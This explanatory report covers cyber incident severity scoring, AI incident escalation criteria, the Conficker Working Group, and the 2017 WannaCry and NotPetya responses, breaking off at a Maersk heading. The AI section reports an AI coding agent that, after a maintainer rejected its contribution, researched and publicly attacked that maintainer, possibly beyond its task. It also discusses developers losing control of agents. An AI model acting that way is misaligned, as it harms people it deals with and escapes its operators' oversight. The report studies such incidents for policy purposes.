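*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends combining evidence of exploitation with an organization's own exposure and the likely effect on its business. CISA promotes a decision tree, called SSVC, that takes roughly this approach. Users answer a series of questions that lead to an action, such as fixing the flaw at once, rather than to a numerical score. One question combines the system's importance to the organization's mission with the possible harm to the public. If the harm could be irreversible, the answer is "high" even when the system hardly matters to the mission.

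### Do assessors agree?

Two competent people can score the same flaw differently. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) checks samples of scores that other organizations submit. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 06/13/2026* (2026), NIST's analysts and VulnCheck agreed on 270 of 320 choices across 40 flaws, or 84.4%. For one flaw, VulnCheck's assessor decided that an attacker needed no access rights, while NIST's assessor thought that anyone attacking from the machine itself would probably need some. If such a flaw has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, requiring some access rights lowers its score from 8.4 to 7.8. Both scores are rated High, but near the boundary between two ratings, the same disagreement could determine whether a company treats a fix as an emergency.

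Scores also change with the version of the scoring system. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) notes that version 2 had no separate entry for whether an attack requires a user to do something. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compared four scoring systems and found that they conflict on the same flaws. Some of that conflict is expected because probability and damage are different things, but it becomes a problem when a manager treats the scores as interchangeable.

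There is less evidence about whether scores improve decisions. VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon told CyberScoop that too many defenders spend time on flaws and unproven attack methods that don't deserve it. According to CyberScoop's report on 2025, companies are giving CVSS less weight when they set priorities, and some are turning to lists of exploited flaws. CISA's list has the clearest effect on behavior because each entry comes with a deadline, though the deadline binds only federal agencies.

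### The US formula for incidents

CISA rates events with the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS). An incident handler chooses an answer in each of eight categories. Each answer has a number of points and each category has a weight. The score is the weighted average, from 0 to 100, according to *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*:

Score = sum of (points × weight) ÷ sum of the weights

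CISA's public demonstration, US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, uses the NCISS method with made-up settings instead of the real weights. It advises other organizations to choose their own settings.

Suppose ransomware disables patient records at a federally run hospital. The categories and answers below follow CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, but the points and weights are invented.

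| Category | Answer | Points | Weight | Points × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | A critical service is unavailable | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Information impact | Intruders took health records | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Recoverability | Nobody can predict the recovery time | 70 | 1 | 70 |
| Location of observed activity | Systems that manage the office network | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Observed activity | The intruders have already done damage | 100 | 1 | 100 |
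| Actor characterization | Criminals | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Cross-sector dependency | Few other sectors rely on the hospital | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Potential impact | Moderate national effect if it closed | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | | 10 | 630 |

The score is 630 ÷ 10, or 63. If CISA doubled the weight of functional impact, the total would rise to 830 and the sum of the weights to 12, giving a score of 69. If the boundary between Medium and High were 65, that change in weight would be enough to move the incident from Medium to High. Someone outside CISA can't check such a rating without knowing the weights.

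CISA assigns each score to one of seven levels:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Emergency (black) | Imminent threat to large-scale critical services, the government's stability or American lives |
| Severe (red) | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| High (orange) | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these or on public confidence |
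| Medium (yellow) | May affect them |
| Low (green) | Unlikely to affect them |
| Baseline, minor (blue) | Highly unlikely to affect them |
| Baseline, negligible (white) | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

Speed limits the accuracy of the first rating. A civilian federal agency has one hour to notify CISA after its main security team identifies an incident, and CISA aims to reply with a rating within another hour. The agency may not yet know what the intruders took, so CISA lets it submit estimates and correct them later. CISA's own staff answer the questions about the actor, cross-sector dependency and potential impact.

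### Who acts on the score

When an incident is rated High or above, CISA suggests that the affected agency declare a "major incident". The agency decides, and if it declares one, it must tell Congress within seven days. Every major incident also counts as a "significant cyber incident" under Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016. Federal agencies set up a joint group to coordinate their work on these incidents.

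The directive assigns lead agencies by task, not by severity score. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, leads the investigation; the Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads technical help for victims; and the Director of National Intelligence's office leads intelligence support. An annex to the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* lists the severity levels beside the scale for activating the federal disaster coordination center, so that officials can compare a cyberattack with a physical emergency.

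*Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), from CISSM at the University of Maryland, rated 3,900 denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, by scope, magnitude and duration. Only five were severe enough to be a priority for prevention and perhaps to need government involvement. The study covers one type of attack, but it shows how useful an incident score can be when the government has few people to send.

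Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sorts incidents into six categories, which largely determine who leads the response. Ministers take charge of a category 1 incident, a national cyber emergency. The center usually leads on categories 2 and 3, and either it or the National Crime Agency leads on category 4. Police handle most cases in categories 5 and 6. The center put WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware worm that disrupted British hospitals, in category 2.

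The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a separate British body, rates major events from 1 to 5 by factors such as how many organizations they affect and how much they cost, according to IT Brew (2025). The center gave a category 3 rating to the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which it estimated had cost £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 British organizations. It had time to estimate losses because it rates events afterwards and its ratings don't trigger an emergency response. The ratings are useful to insurers and the public, but a scale based on cost and the number of organizations affected will understate the severity of an attack that kills a few patients at one hospital.

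Conard's thesis, *Quantifying the Severity of a Cybersecurity Incident for Incident Reporting* (2024), proposes scoring each affected organization and combining the scores into one for the whole incident. Conard criticizes governments for making companies report incidents without clear plans for using the data. A shared score would give those reports a purpose, if assessors could apply it consistently.

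### When an AI incident should go international

AI developers share no equivalent scale. NIST, NSA and CISA advise them to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, but list such scores under future work. The agencies name only general factors to consider, such as what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company. Until they add more detail, each developer has to create its own scale, and companies may rate the same kind of incident differently.

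*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed method. It covers AI incidents in general and is meant to determine which ones need an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order.

| Criterion | Question | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example as military? | If so, discard |
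| 3. Immediate triggers | Did AI assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons? Did a model's weights leak? Did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognized harm reached level 4 or 5 out of 5? | Escalate if it also spreads across borders |
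| 6. Cross-border spread | Does containing it require several countries? | Alert, or escalate if the harm is severe |
| 7. Irreversibility | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? | A separate ground for escalation |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that others share? | If so, alert |

The first two criteria filter out irrelevant cases. "Escalate" means that countries should coordinate a response, while "alert" means sharing information or offering support. The immediate triggers follow the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. A developer may detect the theft of its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, but never learn what the thieves do with them, so waiting for proof of harm could mean acting too late.

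Current laws mostly require proof of harm. Under California's SB 53, a leak of model weights must be reported only if it results in death, injury or property damage, according to Gomez and colleagues. Another SB 53 threshold, set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, leaves out many serious events. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's financial rules, which have several lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or two affected countries.

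The team tested its criteria on ten cases. It classified five as "escalate", including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. It classified two as "alert" and three as "discard". For each case, the team worked out which criterion would have applied and on what evidence, then changed details of the case to see when the result would change.

The hardest cases were harms that accumulate. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok were creating about 6,700 sexualized images an hour of people who hadn't consented. A single image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, so the pattern criterion is needed to capture the combined harm. The team reports that the deepfakes escalated on severity once it had grouped them, but also that they didn't reach level 4 in any single category of harm. These results are hard to reconcile, and the escalation seems to have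 depended more on the team's judgment than on its written scale.

The test has other weaknesses. The people who designed the criteria also applied them, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often the method fails. No criterion can help if nobody has the information needed to apply it. Gomez and Machado (2026) report in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists had to uncover some influence campaigns that left no trace in developers' systems.

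For ongoing harms, such as chatbots worsening some users' mental illness, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an unusual rise instead of waiting for a single event. Banks do this with fraud losses. This approach would require developers to agree on what to count and to publish continuous figures instead of occasional studies.

### An AI agent on the cyber scale

One of the ten cases shows what the US cyber formula would miss. After a software maintainer rejected a contribution from an AI coding agent, the agent researched the maintainer and publicly attacked them. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. If the agent acted without the operator's instruction and went beyond the limits of its task, the case was a control incident.

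On the scale from the hospital example, functional impact gets 0 points because every system kept working. Information impact gets 0 if the agent used only public information. Recoverability, observed activity and location also get 0, since nobody broke into a network. The unknown actor might get 30 points, cross-sector dependency 40 if many industries use the software, and potential impact 20. Dividing the total of 90 by 10 gives a score of 9, compared with 63 for the hospital.

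A low score may be right for the country, since the agent targeted one person. But the formula leaves out the harm to that person's reputation, the pressure on them to accept the agent's work, and the chance that other copies of the model would do the same. It also ignores that nobody knew whom to ask to stop the agent. Gomez and colleagues rated the case an alert, even though they classed it under loss of control and list loss of developer control as an immediate trigger. Their criteria evidently need a clearer definition of losing control.

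The cyber formula handles a leak of model weights better because its options for information impact include stolen trade secrets. But that option is only the fourth of eight on CISA's list and is treated as less severe than the theft of administrators' passwords, while Gomez and colleagues would escalate the leak immediately.

Changing the weights couldn't raise the coding-agent case's score above 40, because a weighted average can't exceed its highest answer. To rate the case properly, CISA would need new categories for harm to people outside the affected systems, whether anyone can stop the agent, and how widely the same model is used.

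## The Conficker Working Group

Some threats require a joint response from organizations that have no existing arrangement for working together. Rival security firms, Microsoft, academics and the operators of the Internet's domain name system formed a temporary coalition against Conficker, a worm that spread to millions of Windows computers starting in November 2008. The coalition kept the worm's author from sending new commands to most of the infected machines, but it did not clean up the machines or catch the author.

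### How infected machines received orders

Conficker infected computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008, about four weeks before the worm appeared, but many owners hadn't installed the patch. Version B, released in late December, also guessed weak passwords and spread through USB sticks. The infected machines formed a botnet, a set of computers that one person can control remotely. The worm's author could have used it to send spam, steal passwords or flood websites with traffic, but at first the machines did little except infect others.

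If every machine in a botnet checks the same address for instructions, defenders can shut that address down. Conficker's author avoided this with a formula that turned each day's date into a list of 250 domain names, made of random letters followed by an ending such as .com or .org. Each infected machine got the date from a well-known website such as Google or Yahoo, calculated the same list and tried every name on it. Version A did this every three hours and version B every two (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, 2009). The author only had to register one of the names and place a new program there, and the machines would download and run it.

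Researchers soon worked out the formula, so they could calculate future lists as easily as the author. But they couldn't use the names to make infected machines delete the worm, because a machine would run a program only if the author had signed it with a secret key. The best they could do was register the names before the author did.

The group pointed the domain names it registered to its own servers, known as sinkholes. A sinkhole records the network address of each infected machine that contacts it but sends no instructions. Researchers can then estimate how far a worm has spread, and Internet providers can identify infected customers.

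### From one firm to a coalition

In November 2008, the security company FireEye had tried to stop Srizbi, a spam botnet, by registering domain names before its owners could. This worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford the names and Srizbi's owners regained control.

By January 2009 another company, Support Intelligence, was doing the same against Conficker at its own expense. Versions A and B generated different lists of domain names, so the company had to register 500 names a day. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response* (2009), which reprints a case study by Microsoft, puts the cost at thousands of dollars a day. On 28 January Support Intelligence asked for financial relief from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system. Microsoft, Symantec and others contributed money, but according to ICANN's account of the response, *Conficker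 Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), the work still depended precariously on one person.

On 3 February the people already fighting Conficker briefed ICANN's managers and lawyers in Atlanta, where ICANN happened to be holding a meeting about threats to the naming system. The FBI attended, along with VeriSign, Afilias and Neustar, three companies that ran registries. A registry keeps the master list of names under one ending, or top-level domain. The three companies ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz, which were all the endings that version A used and five of the eight that version B used. They could block names in the master lists, so nobody would have to buy them one at a time.

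The registries' contracts with ICANN made it difficult to keep reserving names until 1 April, partly because the contracts required fees for registered names. ICANN waived the fees, which it said nobody had asked it to do before, and its lawyers agreed to handle the other exemptions the registries needed.

China's .cn was one of the other three domain endings used by Conficker's version B. The coalition worried that China might not cooperate, but the .cn registry agreed to do so soon after a public holiday. Some analysts said the registry even took over names that already had owners, without investigating them first. China kept its own sinkhole data, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused friction.

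The coalition, which later settled on the name Conficker Working Group, announced itself on 12 February, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's author. By then the group had secured every domain name that infected machines would try over the next ten days.

### Fifty thousand names a day

Four days after the announcement, Conficker's author responded with a revised version B that could receive updates without a domain name. Around the start of March, researchers found version C, which Microsoft called D. It would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April.

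| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seen | 21 November 2008 | 29 December 2008 | About 1 March 2009 |
| Names generated each day | 250 | 250 | 50,000 |
| Top-level domains | 5 | 8 | 110 |
| Names each machine tried | All 250, every 3 hours | All 250, every 2 hours | 500, once a day |

Sources give different numbers of top-level domains. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, gives 116 in some places and 110 in others, without explaining the difference. The lower figure is more reliable, because Leder and Werner found 110 in the worm's code (*Know Your Enemy*, 2009). Only one of these, .cn, was also on the earlier versions' lists, so the group had to cover 117 top-level domains across all three versions.

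Most of the new domain endings belonged to countries, and each country's registry had its own rules. ICANN had about a month to coordinate an emergency response with all of them, which it had never tried before. Some of its contact details were wrong or led to people who had no authority to act. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. The registries were no better prepared. Half of those at a meeting in Sydney that June had been among Conficker's targets, and according to Ritchie (2009), who worked for Canada's registry, they had had no established channel for such requests, no mechanism for blocking names and no policy on when to do so.

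Some registries refused to block names without a court order. One order might have covered many days of names, since anyone with the formula could calculate the lists months ahead, but there was little time to get an order in each country. Most registries took part, but Microsoft's case study probably overstates their cooperation when it says all 110 top-level domains cooperated, since both Piscitello and the Rendon Group describe registries that held back.

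Version C also produced shorter domain names, of four to nine letters, so 150 to 200 a day matched existing websites. Someone had to check each match before a registry blocked it. Even the earlier lists had included a name that belonged to Southwest Airlines, and infected machines were due to contact it on 13 March. The airline pointed the name at one of the group's sinkholes so that millions of machines wouldn't overwhelm its website.

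### What one missed name could do

Each machine running version C picked 500 of the day's 50,000 names at random, as Fitzgibbon and Wood (2009), in *Conficker.C*, confirmed from the code. The chance that it would pick any particular name was therefore 500 ÷ 50,000, or 1%. If the group missed one name and the author registered it, about 1% of the machines would reach it that day. If the author got *n* names, each for one day, the share of machines that reached at least one would be:

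Share reached = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Missed names that the author registers | Share of version C machines reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Version C generated 1.5 million names in 30 days. If the group had blocked 99.98% of them, 300 would still have been open, enough for the worm's author to reach nearly every machine. The author would have reached about as many machines by using those names on one day as by spreading them over the month, because each machine made a new selection every day.

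Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) estimates that one domain name a day would reach a third of infected machines within a month. Compounding a 1% daily chance of reaching each machine over 30 days gives 26%. Adding 1% for each day gives 30%, but that counts some machines more than once. These estimates assume that every machine is online daily and that each name stays up all day. If defenders took a name down after six hours, it would reach only about a quarter as many machines. However, machines infected with version C could pass a program directly to one another, so the worm's author needed to reach only a few at first.

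Version B left even less room for error. Every machine tried all 250 names twelve times a day, so one missed name exposed nearly every version B machine online. On 10 and 17 March the group failed to register a name on version B's list, mainly because of human error, and Conficker's author used the gaps to upgrade machines to version C. The Rendon Group mentions two missed names in one passage and three in another. An earlier upgrade on 5 March might account for the third.

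Nearly a million machines moved to version C. Porras and colleagues had put the number of active version B machines below three million, so a few missed domain names let Conficker's author update at least a third of them. The rest may have stayed on version B because they were offline or because the author's server couldn't handle so many requests at once.

Nothing happened on 1 April, although newspapers and television had predicted trouble. A week later, the author updated version C machines by having them pass a new program to one another, without using domain names. The program installed software for sending spam and a fake antivirus product that asked victims for money, and was set to remove itself on 3 May. Defenders had no equivalent way to block this channel, according to *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009). The group's success was therefore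 limited to version A, which the author apparently never managed to upgrade, and to the version B machines that had not moved to C. A later DNS-OARC presentation, *Does the DGA work*, calls version C "not possible to contain" by registering names.

### What the participants thought of it

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Conficker Working Group for a study it completed in June 2010. All but one considered the working group at least a qualified success in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. They were much harsher about the cleanup of infected computers, which some called a "complete failure".

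The number of infected machines is uncertain, because several computers can share one network address and one computer can use several. In October 2009 the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks botnets, still counted about seven million infected systems. Version C clearly shrank, from more than a million addresses in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December, while the total for versions A and B hardly fell.

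Owners who had ignored the patch were unlikely to notice a worm that barely slowed their computers. Many of them used pirated copies of Windows and did not install updates. Conficker also turned off automatic updates and blocked security companies' websites. People who had cleaned their machines reinfected them from USB sticks. The sinkholes supplied lists of addresses, but only Internet providers could match them to customers, and the group contacted providers haphazardly through personal acquaintances. One member pointed out that some companies earned money by cleaning up one provider's network, but that nobody had a reason to pay for cleaning up the whole Internet.

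Nobody had publicly identified Conficker's author by the time of the study. Members saw finding the author as a job for the police, though some did not know how to help without getting involved in a court case.

The work also wore people out. Many members had other full-time jobs and did this work at night and on weekends. When asked what advice they would give themselves a year earlier, they most often said to prepare for a longer effort. They had expected to hold off Conficker's author for a short time while Microsoft and antivirus companies fixed the problem, and they never agreed on when to stop. By the end of 2009, some country registries were refusing to keep blocking version C's domain names. One interviewee thought that Zeus, another family of malicious software, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

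US officials contributed little as a group. Staff from the US national response team joined the mailing list only in mid-March, six weeks after the Atlanta meeting. Most members who commented said that they gave the government information and got none back, and some complained that officials had copied their research into classified briefings without credit. The government did fund SRI International, the research institute where Porras and colleagues reverse-engineered the worm. Without quick analysis of this kind, the group could not have calculated the lists of domain names.

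The group became harder to run as it grew from a mailing list of nine people to at least 300 by late March. Members could no longer make decisions on the list, and some feared that Conficker's author was reading it. They split into smaller teams for malware analysis, domain registration, sinkhole data, cleanup and publicity, under a core of about a dozen people. Nearly every interviewee considered the split necessary and largely successful, although the teams did not always tell one another what they were doing.

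The members' main recommendations were practical:

- Hire two or three people to keep track of daily tasks, and leave most of the expert work to volunteers.
- Agree early on goals, on how to make decisions and on who may use the data.
- Keep sinkhole data at a neutral site. The group used Georgia Tech, a university, because competing companies were willing to store data there.
- Set up an official channel for warning the government, so that warnings don't depend on who knows whom.

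They did not recommend a permanent organization for all such threats, because they expected the next one to need different people.

The interviewees were judging their own work, and they reviewed the draft and helped write the recommendations, so their criticism is more convincing than their praise. Piscitello reached similar conclusions from ICANN's side. He found that blocking lists of domain names did not scale, that nobody had kept a full record of what the group did, and that volunteers of this caliber might not be available for two emergencies at once. He warned against entirely replacing voluntary groups with formal bodies, which some people can't or won't join.

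ICANN acted on part of this by creating a standing procedure that lets the registries for endings such as .com request a contract waiver during a security threat, including for steps they have already taken. The country registries at the Sydney meeting voted unanimously for a procedure to contact one another in an emergency.

### Did the author give up too easily?

The Conficker botnet never carried out the large attack that many people feared, and the group's members regard this as their main achievement. But the botnet's author may never have planned one. Some researchers suspected that Conficker was a distraction or a test of the Internet's defenses. Several interviewees said that a determined author would have found another mistake to exploit.

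The author was clearly trying to get around the blocking in February and March. The revised version B and version C both appeared within about three weeks of the announcement, and both had new features for this purpose. The author also exploited the domain names that the group missed in March, which suggests that the author regularly looked for gaps.

The author's effort seems to have stopped after April, though millions of machines were still infected and checking for instructions. The author may have decided that the botnet had attracted too much attention to be worth using. If so, the group deserves some of the credit, though more as a deterrent than as a barrier. The fake antivirus scheme suggests the author was interested in money, and there were easier ways for a criminal to make it than fighting Microsoft and most of the world's registries.

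The group made the botnet much harder to use during the months when its author was most active. Its record does not show that it could have held out for years against someone who kept trying, and the arithmetic for version C suggests it could not have.

### Why it was possible

Conficker relied on domain names, which work only if a registry lists them, and three companies ran most of the domain endings that versions A and B used. Once those companies agreed to help, the defenders mainly had to send them accurate lists of names. Conficker's author reduced this advantage first by spreading the names over more than 100 registries and then by avoiding domain names entirely.

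The other condition was that the core members already knew and trusted one another, much as the early members of FIRST did. One interviewee estimated that 80 to 90% of the names would reappear on the lists of other such efforts. This trust let competitors start working together within days, without contracts. Relying on existing relationships also left out people who could have helped. One researcher who joined more than a month late said "nobody invited us", and SRI had no one in the group when SRI published its first analysis.

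### Later takedowns

Later coalitions kept using sinkholes and included many of the same people, but the police took a larger role. In 2014 the FBI and its foreign partners disrupted GameOver Zeus, a botnet that criminals used to steal from bank accounts. Its machines passed orders to one another and fell back on a changing list of domain names if that failed, so blocking the names alone would not have worked. Researchers fed the machines false addresses that led them to a sinkhole, while a US court order dealt with the domain names. One of the researchers, Tillmann Werner, had helped analyze Conficker for *Know Your Enemy*. US prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet but could not get him out of Russia.

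A more recent case is Operation Endgame, a series of international police actions against the services that criminals use to break into computers. In November 2025, Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated a round that took down or disrupted more than 1,000 servers. The targets were Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords; VenomRAT, which gives criminals remote control of a computer; and the Elysium botnet. Greek police had arrested the main suspect behind VenomRAT a few days earlier. The private partners included Shadowserver and Team Cymru, both members of the Conficker Working Group.

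Police can seize servers and arrest people, which the volunteers of 2009 could not do. Police can also get court orders, so companies don't have to decide for themselves whether to block a customer. But investigations and warrants take time, and a suspect in a country that refuses to cooperate may stay free to build another botnet. Cleaning up infected computers still depends largely on their owners and Internet providers.

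## The responses to WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017

In 2017 two attacks spread through Windows computers around the world within hours, which left no time to assemble a coalition like the one against Conficker. WannaCry appeared on 12 May, encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. A researcher stopped it that afternoon by registering a domain name, though he didn't realize this until the evening. NotPetya appeared on 27 June and could not be stopped this way. One of its largest victims, the shipping company Maersk, recovered mainly with help from suppliers and other companies.

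### The flaw and the patch

Both attacks exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Microsoft released a patch for the versions it still supported on 14 March 2017. In April an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that allegedly came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to Global Security Mag's *WannaCry Ransomware Outburst*. One of the tools, EternalBlue, used the flaw to take control of a computer without its user doing anything.

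WannaCry was a worm that combined ransomware with the EternalBlue exploit. Each infected computer searched its own network and the wider Internet for other vulnerable machines and copied the worm to them. Defenders had about two months to install the patch before the attack, but only hours to respond once the worm began to spread.

### 12 May, hour by hour

The timeline below draws mainly on two accounts. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending auditor, examines how the National Health Service (NHS) in England responded. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is a blog post by Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic who writes as MalwareTech. NHS trusts are the public bodies that run hospitals and other services.

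| British time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 am | Infected computers start looking up a domain name that nobody has registered |
| Late morning | The first NHS trusts report problems |
| 1:06 pm | NHS England's emergency team first hears of the attack |
| About 2:30 pm | Hutchins returns from lunch to find a flood of reports from the health service |
| About 3 pm | Hutchins registers the domain name, and new copies of the worm stop encrypting files |
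| 4 pm | NHS England declares a major incident |
| About 6:30 pm | Hutchins begins to learn what the registration did |
| 6:45 pm | Officials decide that NHS England will lead the response |

Hutchins had seen only routine reports that morning on Britain's threat-sharing platform. By the afternoon, health service computers were failing all over the country at once, so he suspected that the program was spreading by itself. A fellow researcher known as Kafeine helped him get a copy. When he ran it on an isolated system, it tried to contact an unregistered domain name. He registered the name and pointed it at a sinkhole. He had registered several thousand such names in the previous year to count infected machines and look for ways to disable the software that controlled them.

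Hutchins thinks the worm's creators used the domain name to check whether someone was studying their program. Researchers often run malicious software in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and some sandboxes respond to requests for any domain name, even an unregistered one. WannaCry requested an unregistered name and shut down if it got a response. Every copy requested the same name, so once Hutchins had registered it, new copies everywhere behaved as if they were in a sandbox.

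It took more than three hours for anyone at Marcus Hutchins's company to understand that his registration of a domain had stopped the WannaCry worm. An analyst at Talos, Cisco's security research group, couldn't get Hutchins's sample to run, and neither of them knew why. Then a colleague told Hutchins that the registration had triggered the encryption. Darien Huss, a researcher at the US security company Proofpoint, had just posted the opposite conclusion on Twitter. Hutchins ran the worm twice to check. It did nothing while it could reach the domain, and it encrypted his test files when he blocked the connection.

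*Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* (Neino, 2017) gives the time of the registration. Neino implies that his team recognized the check before registering the name, but Hutchins's account, written the next day, better explains the confusion that followed. The kill switch was already working when NHS England declared a major incident, although the National Audit Office dates it to the evening, probably because that is when people learned of it.

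### What responders told one another

Response teams and police mainly relayed what others had found. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made sure nobody mistook Hutchins's sinkhole for the criminals' server, and used the sinkhole's data to notify British victims. The FBI and Shadowserver did the same for victims elsewhere. Neino called these notifications the response's largest success, "though incomplete". The Spanish government's team warned of a mass attack on Spanish organizations, and CERT-EU (2017), which serves the EU's institutions, cited that warning in its own advisory. The EU's national teams also used their new network in a real incident for the first time, according to the Council of the EU's *Cybersecurity* (2017).

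Microsoft issued an emergency patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security held calls with companies twice a day and exchanged indicators with Symantec. Symantec's chief technology officer, Hugh Thompson, told a U.S. House hearing in June that the collaboration was one of the most successful of its kind that the company had joined. Neino, however, testified that nobody had communicated a clear course of action. Both may be right, since a large security company on the calls would have been much better informed than most victims.

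Someone also had to keep the sinkhole running. Unknown attackers tried to knock it offline, which would have let new copies of the worm encrypt files again. Over the following month the sinkhole blocked more than 60 million infection attempts, including about 275,000 at one American hospital in two days. Machines already running the worm probably kept spreading it to others, but the new copies shut down when they reached the domain. On 15 May Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) announced that the company had registered a new variant's kill-switch domain. Hutchins warned that the worm's creators could simply remove the domain check.

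Estimates of how many computers WannaCry infected vary widely:

- ENISA's *WannaCry Ransomware* (2017), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives about 190,000 computers in more than 150 countries.
- The National Audit Office gives more than 200,000 in at least 100 countries.
- Davis, in *WannaCry hackers just getting started, former federal CISO says*, cites conservative estimates of about 300,000 in some 150 countries.
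- Neino estimates that the worm affected between one and two million systems before the kill switch took effect.

Neino extrapolated from traffic his company recorded later. The number of connections to a sinkhole does not reliably indicate the number of machines, as the Conficker group found. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion, the latter from the risk-modeling company Cyence.

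### What went wrong in the health service

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, locking 34 of them out of devices, and infected 595 doctors' practices. The NHS counted 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated the full number at about 19,500. At least 139 patients had an urgent appointment for suspected cancer canceled. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. Trusts reported no harm to patients, and officials said nobody in the NHS paid the ransom.

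The Department of Health was warned in two official reviews in July 2016 that cyberattacks could cut doctors off from patient records. It published its formal response a year later, two months after WannaCry. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April 2017 asking trusts to install Microsoft's patch. But it couldn't order them to comply, and there was no official system for checking whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them had failed.

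Every infected NHS organization was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available, so old software was a smaller problem than people often assume. Trusts could also have kept the worm out by managing their firewalls properly. Medical equipment was harder to protect because some scanners had Windows XP built in, and only the manufacturers could update them.

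The department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally. Staff didn't know whom to call, so some reported the attack to NHS England, some to NHS Digital and others to the local police. Several bodies sent advice back, but many trusts couldn't receive it by e-mail because the worm had hit their systems or they had shut them down as a precaution.

The confusion itself caused disruption. WannaCry disrupted 46 NHS trusts that were not locked out of their devices, which is more than the number that were. Some of the 46 had switched off their systems because no central advice reached them in time, while others shared data or systems with an infected trust. The National Audit Office doesn't say how many fell into each group, so it is unclear how much disruption earlier advice would have prevented.

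NHS staff improvised by sharing information over WhatsApp on their own phones, which trusts and national bodies said worked well. NHS England's IT team had no on-call arrangements, but its staff came in voluntarily. NHS Digital sent 54 staff to hospitals, and by Sunday evening 44% of doctors' practices had installed the necessary patches. NHS England ended the emergency on 19 May. In 2018 the Department of Health and Social Care estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million.

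### NotPetya and the accounting software

Microsoft found evidence that some NotPetya infections began with the update process of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program, according to ENISA's *EU operational cooperation under test for the second time* (2017). A company could therefore be infected by updating software it trusted. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but it destroyed files, and paying didn't bring them back.

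NotPetya spread within a network by using EternalBlue and by stealing the credentials of people who had logged in to an infected machine. With an administrator's credentials, it could enter even computers with the Microsoft patch that would have stopped WannaCry.

NotPetya's early victims included more than 80 companies in Russia and Ukraine, according to TechCentral's *New cyberattack goes global* (2017). The attack also reached government systems in Kyiv, port operators in New York and Rotterdam, the Russian oil company Rosneft and the advertising group WPP. Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* gives the usual damage estimate of $10 billion.

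That total probably leaves out some knock-on losses. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, found that disruption spread from the companies NotPetya hit to their customers, which amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. Roland (2020), in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, reported that an early version of the study put customers' losses alone at $15 billion.

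Researchers found no domain name that would switch NotPetya off everywhere, but they found that it wouldn't run on a computer that already held a file with a particular name. Someone had to put that file on each machine, and few companies had time. The EU's national teams exchanged information again, and ENISA praised their speed but gave no measure of the exchange's effect on the damage.

### How Maersk recovered

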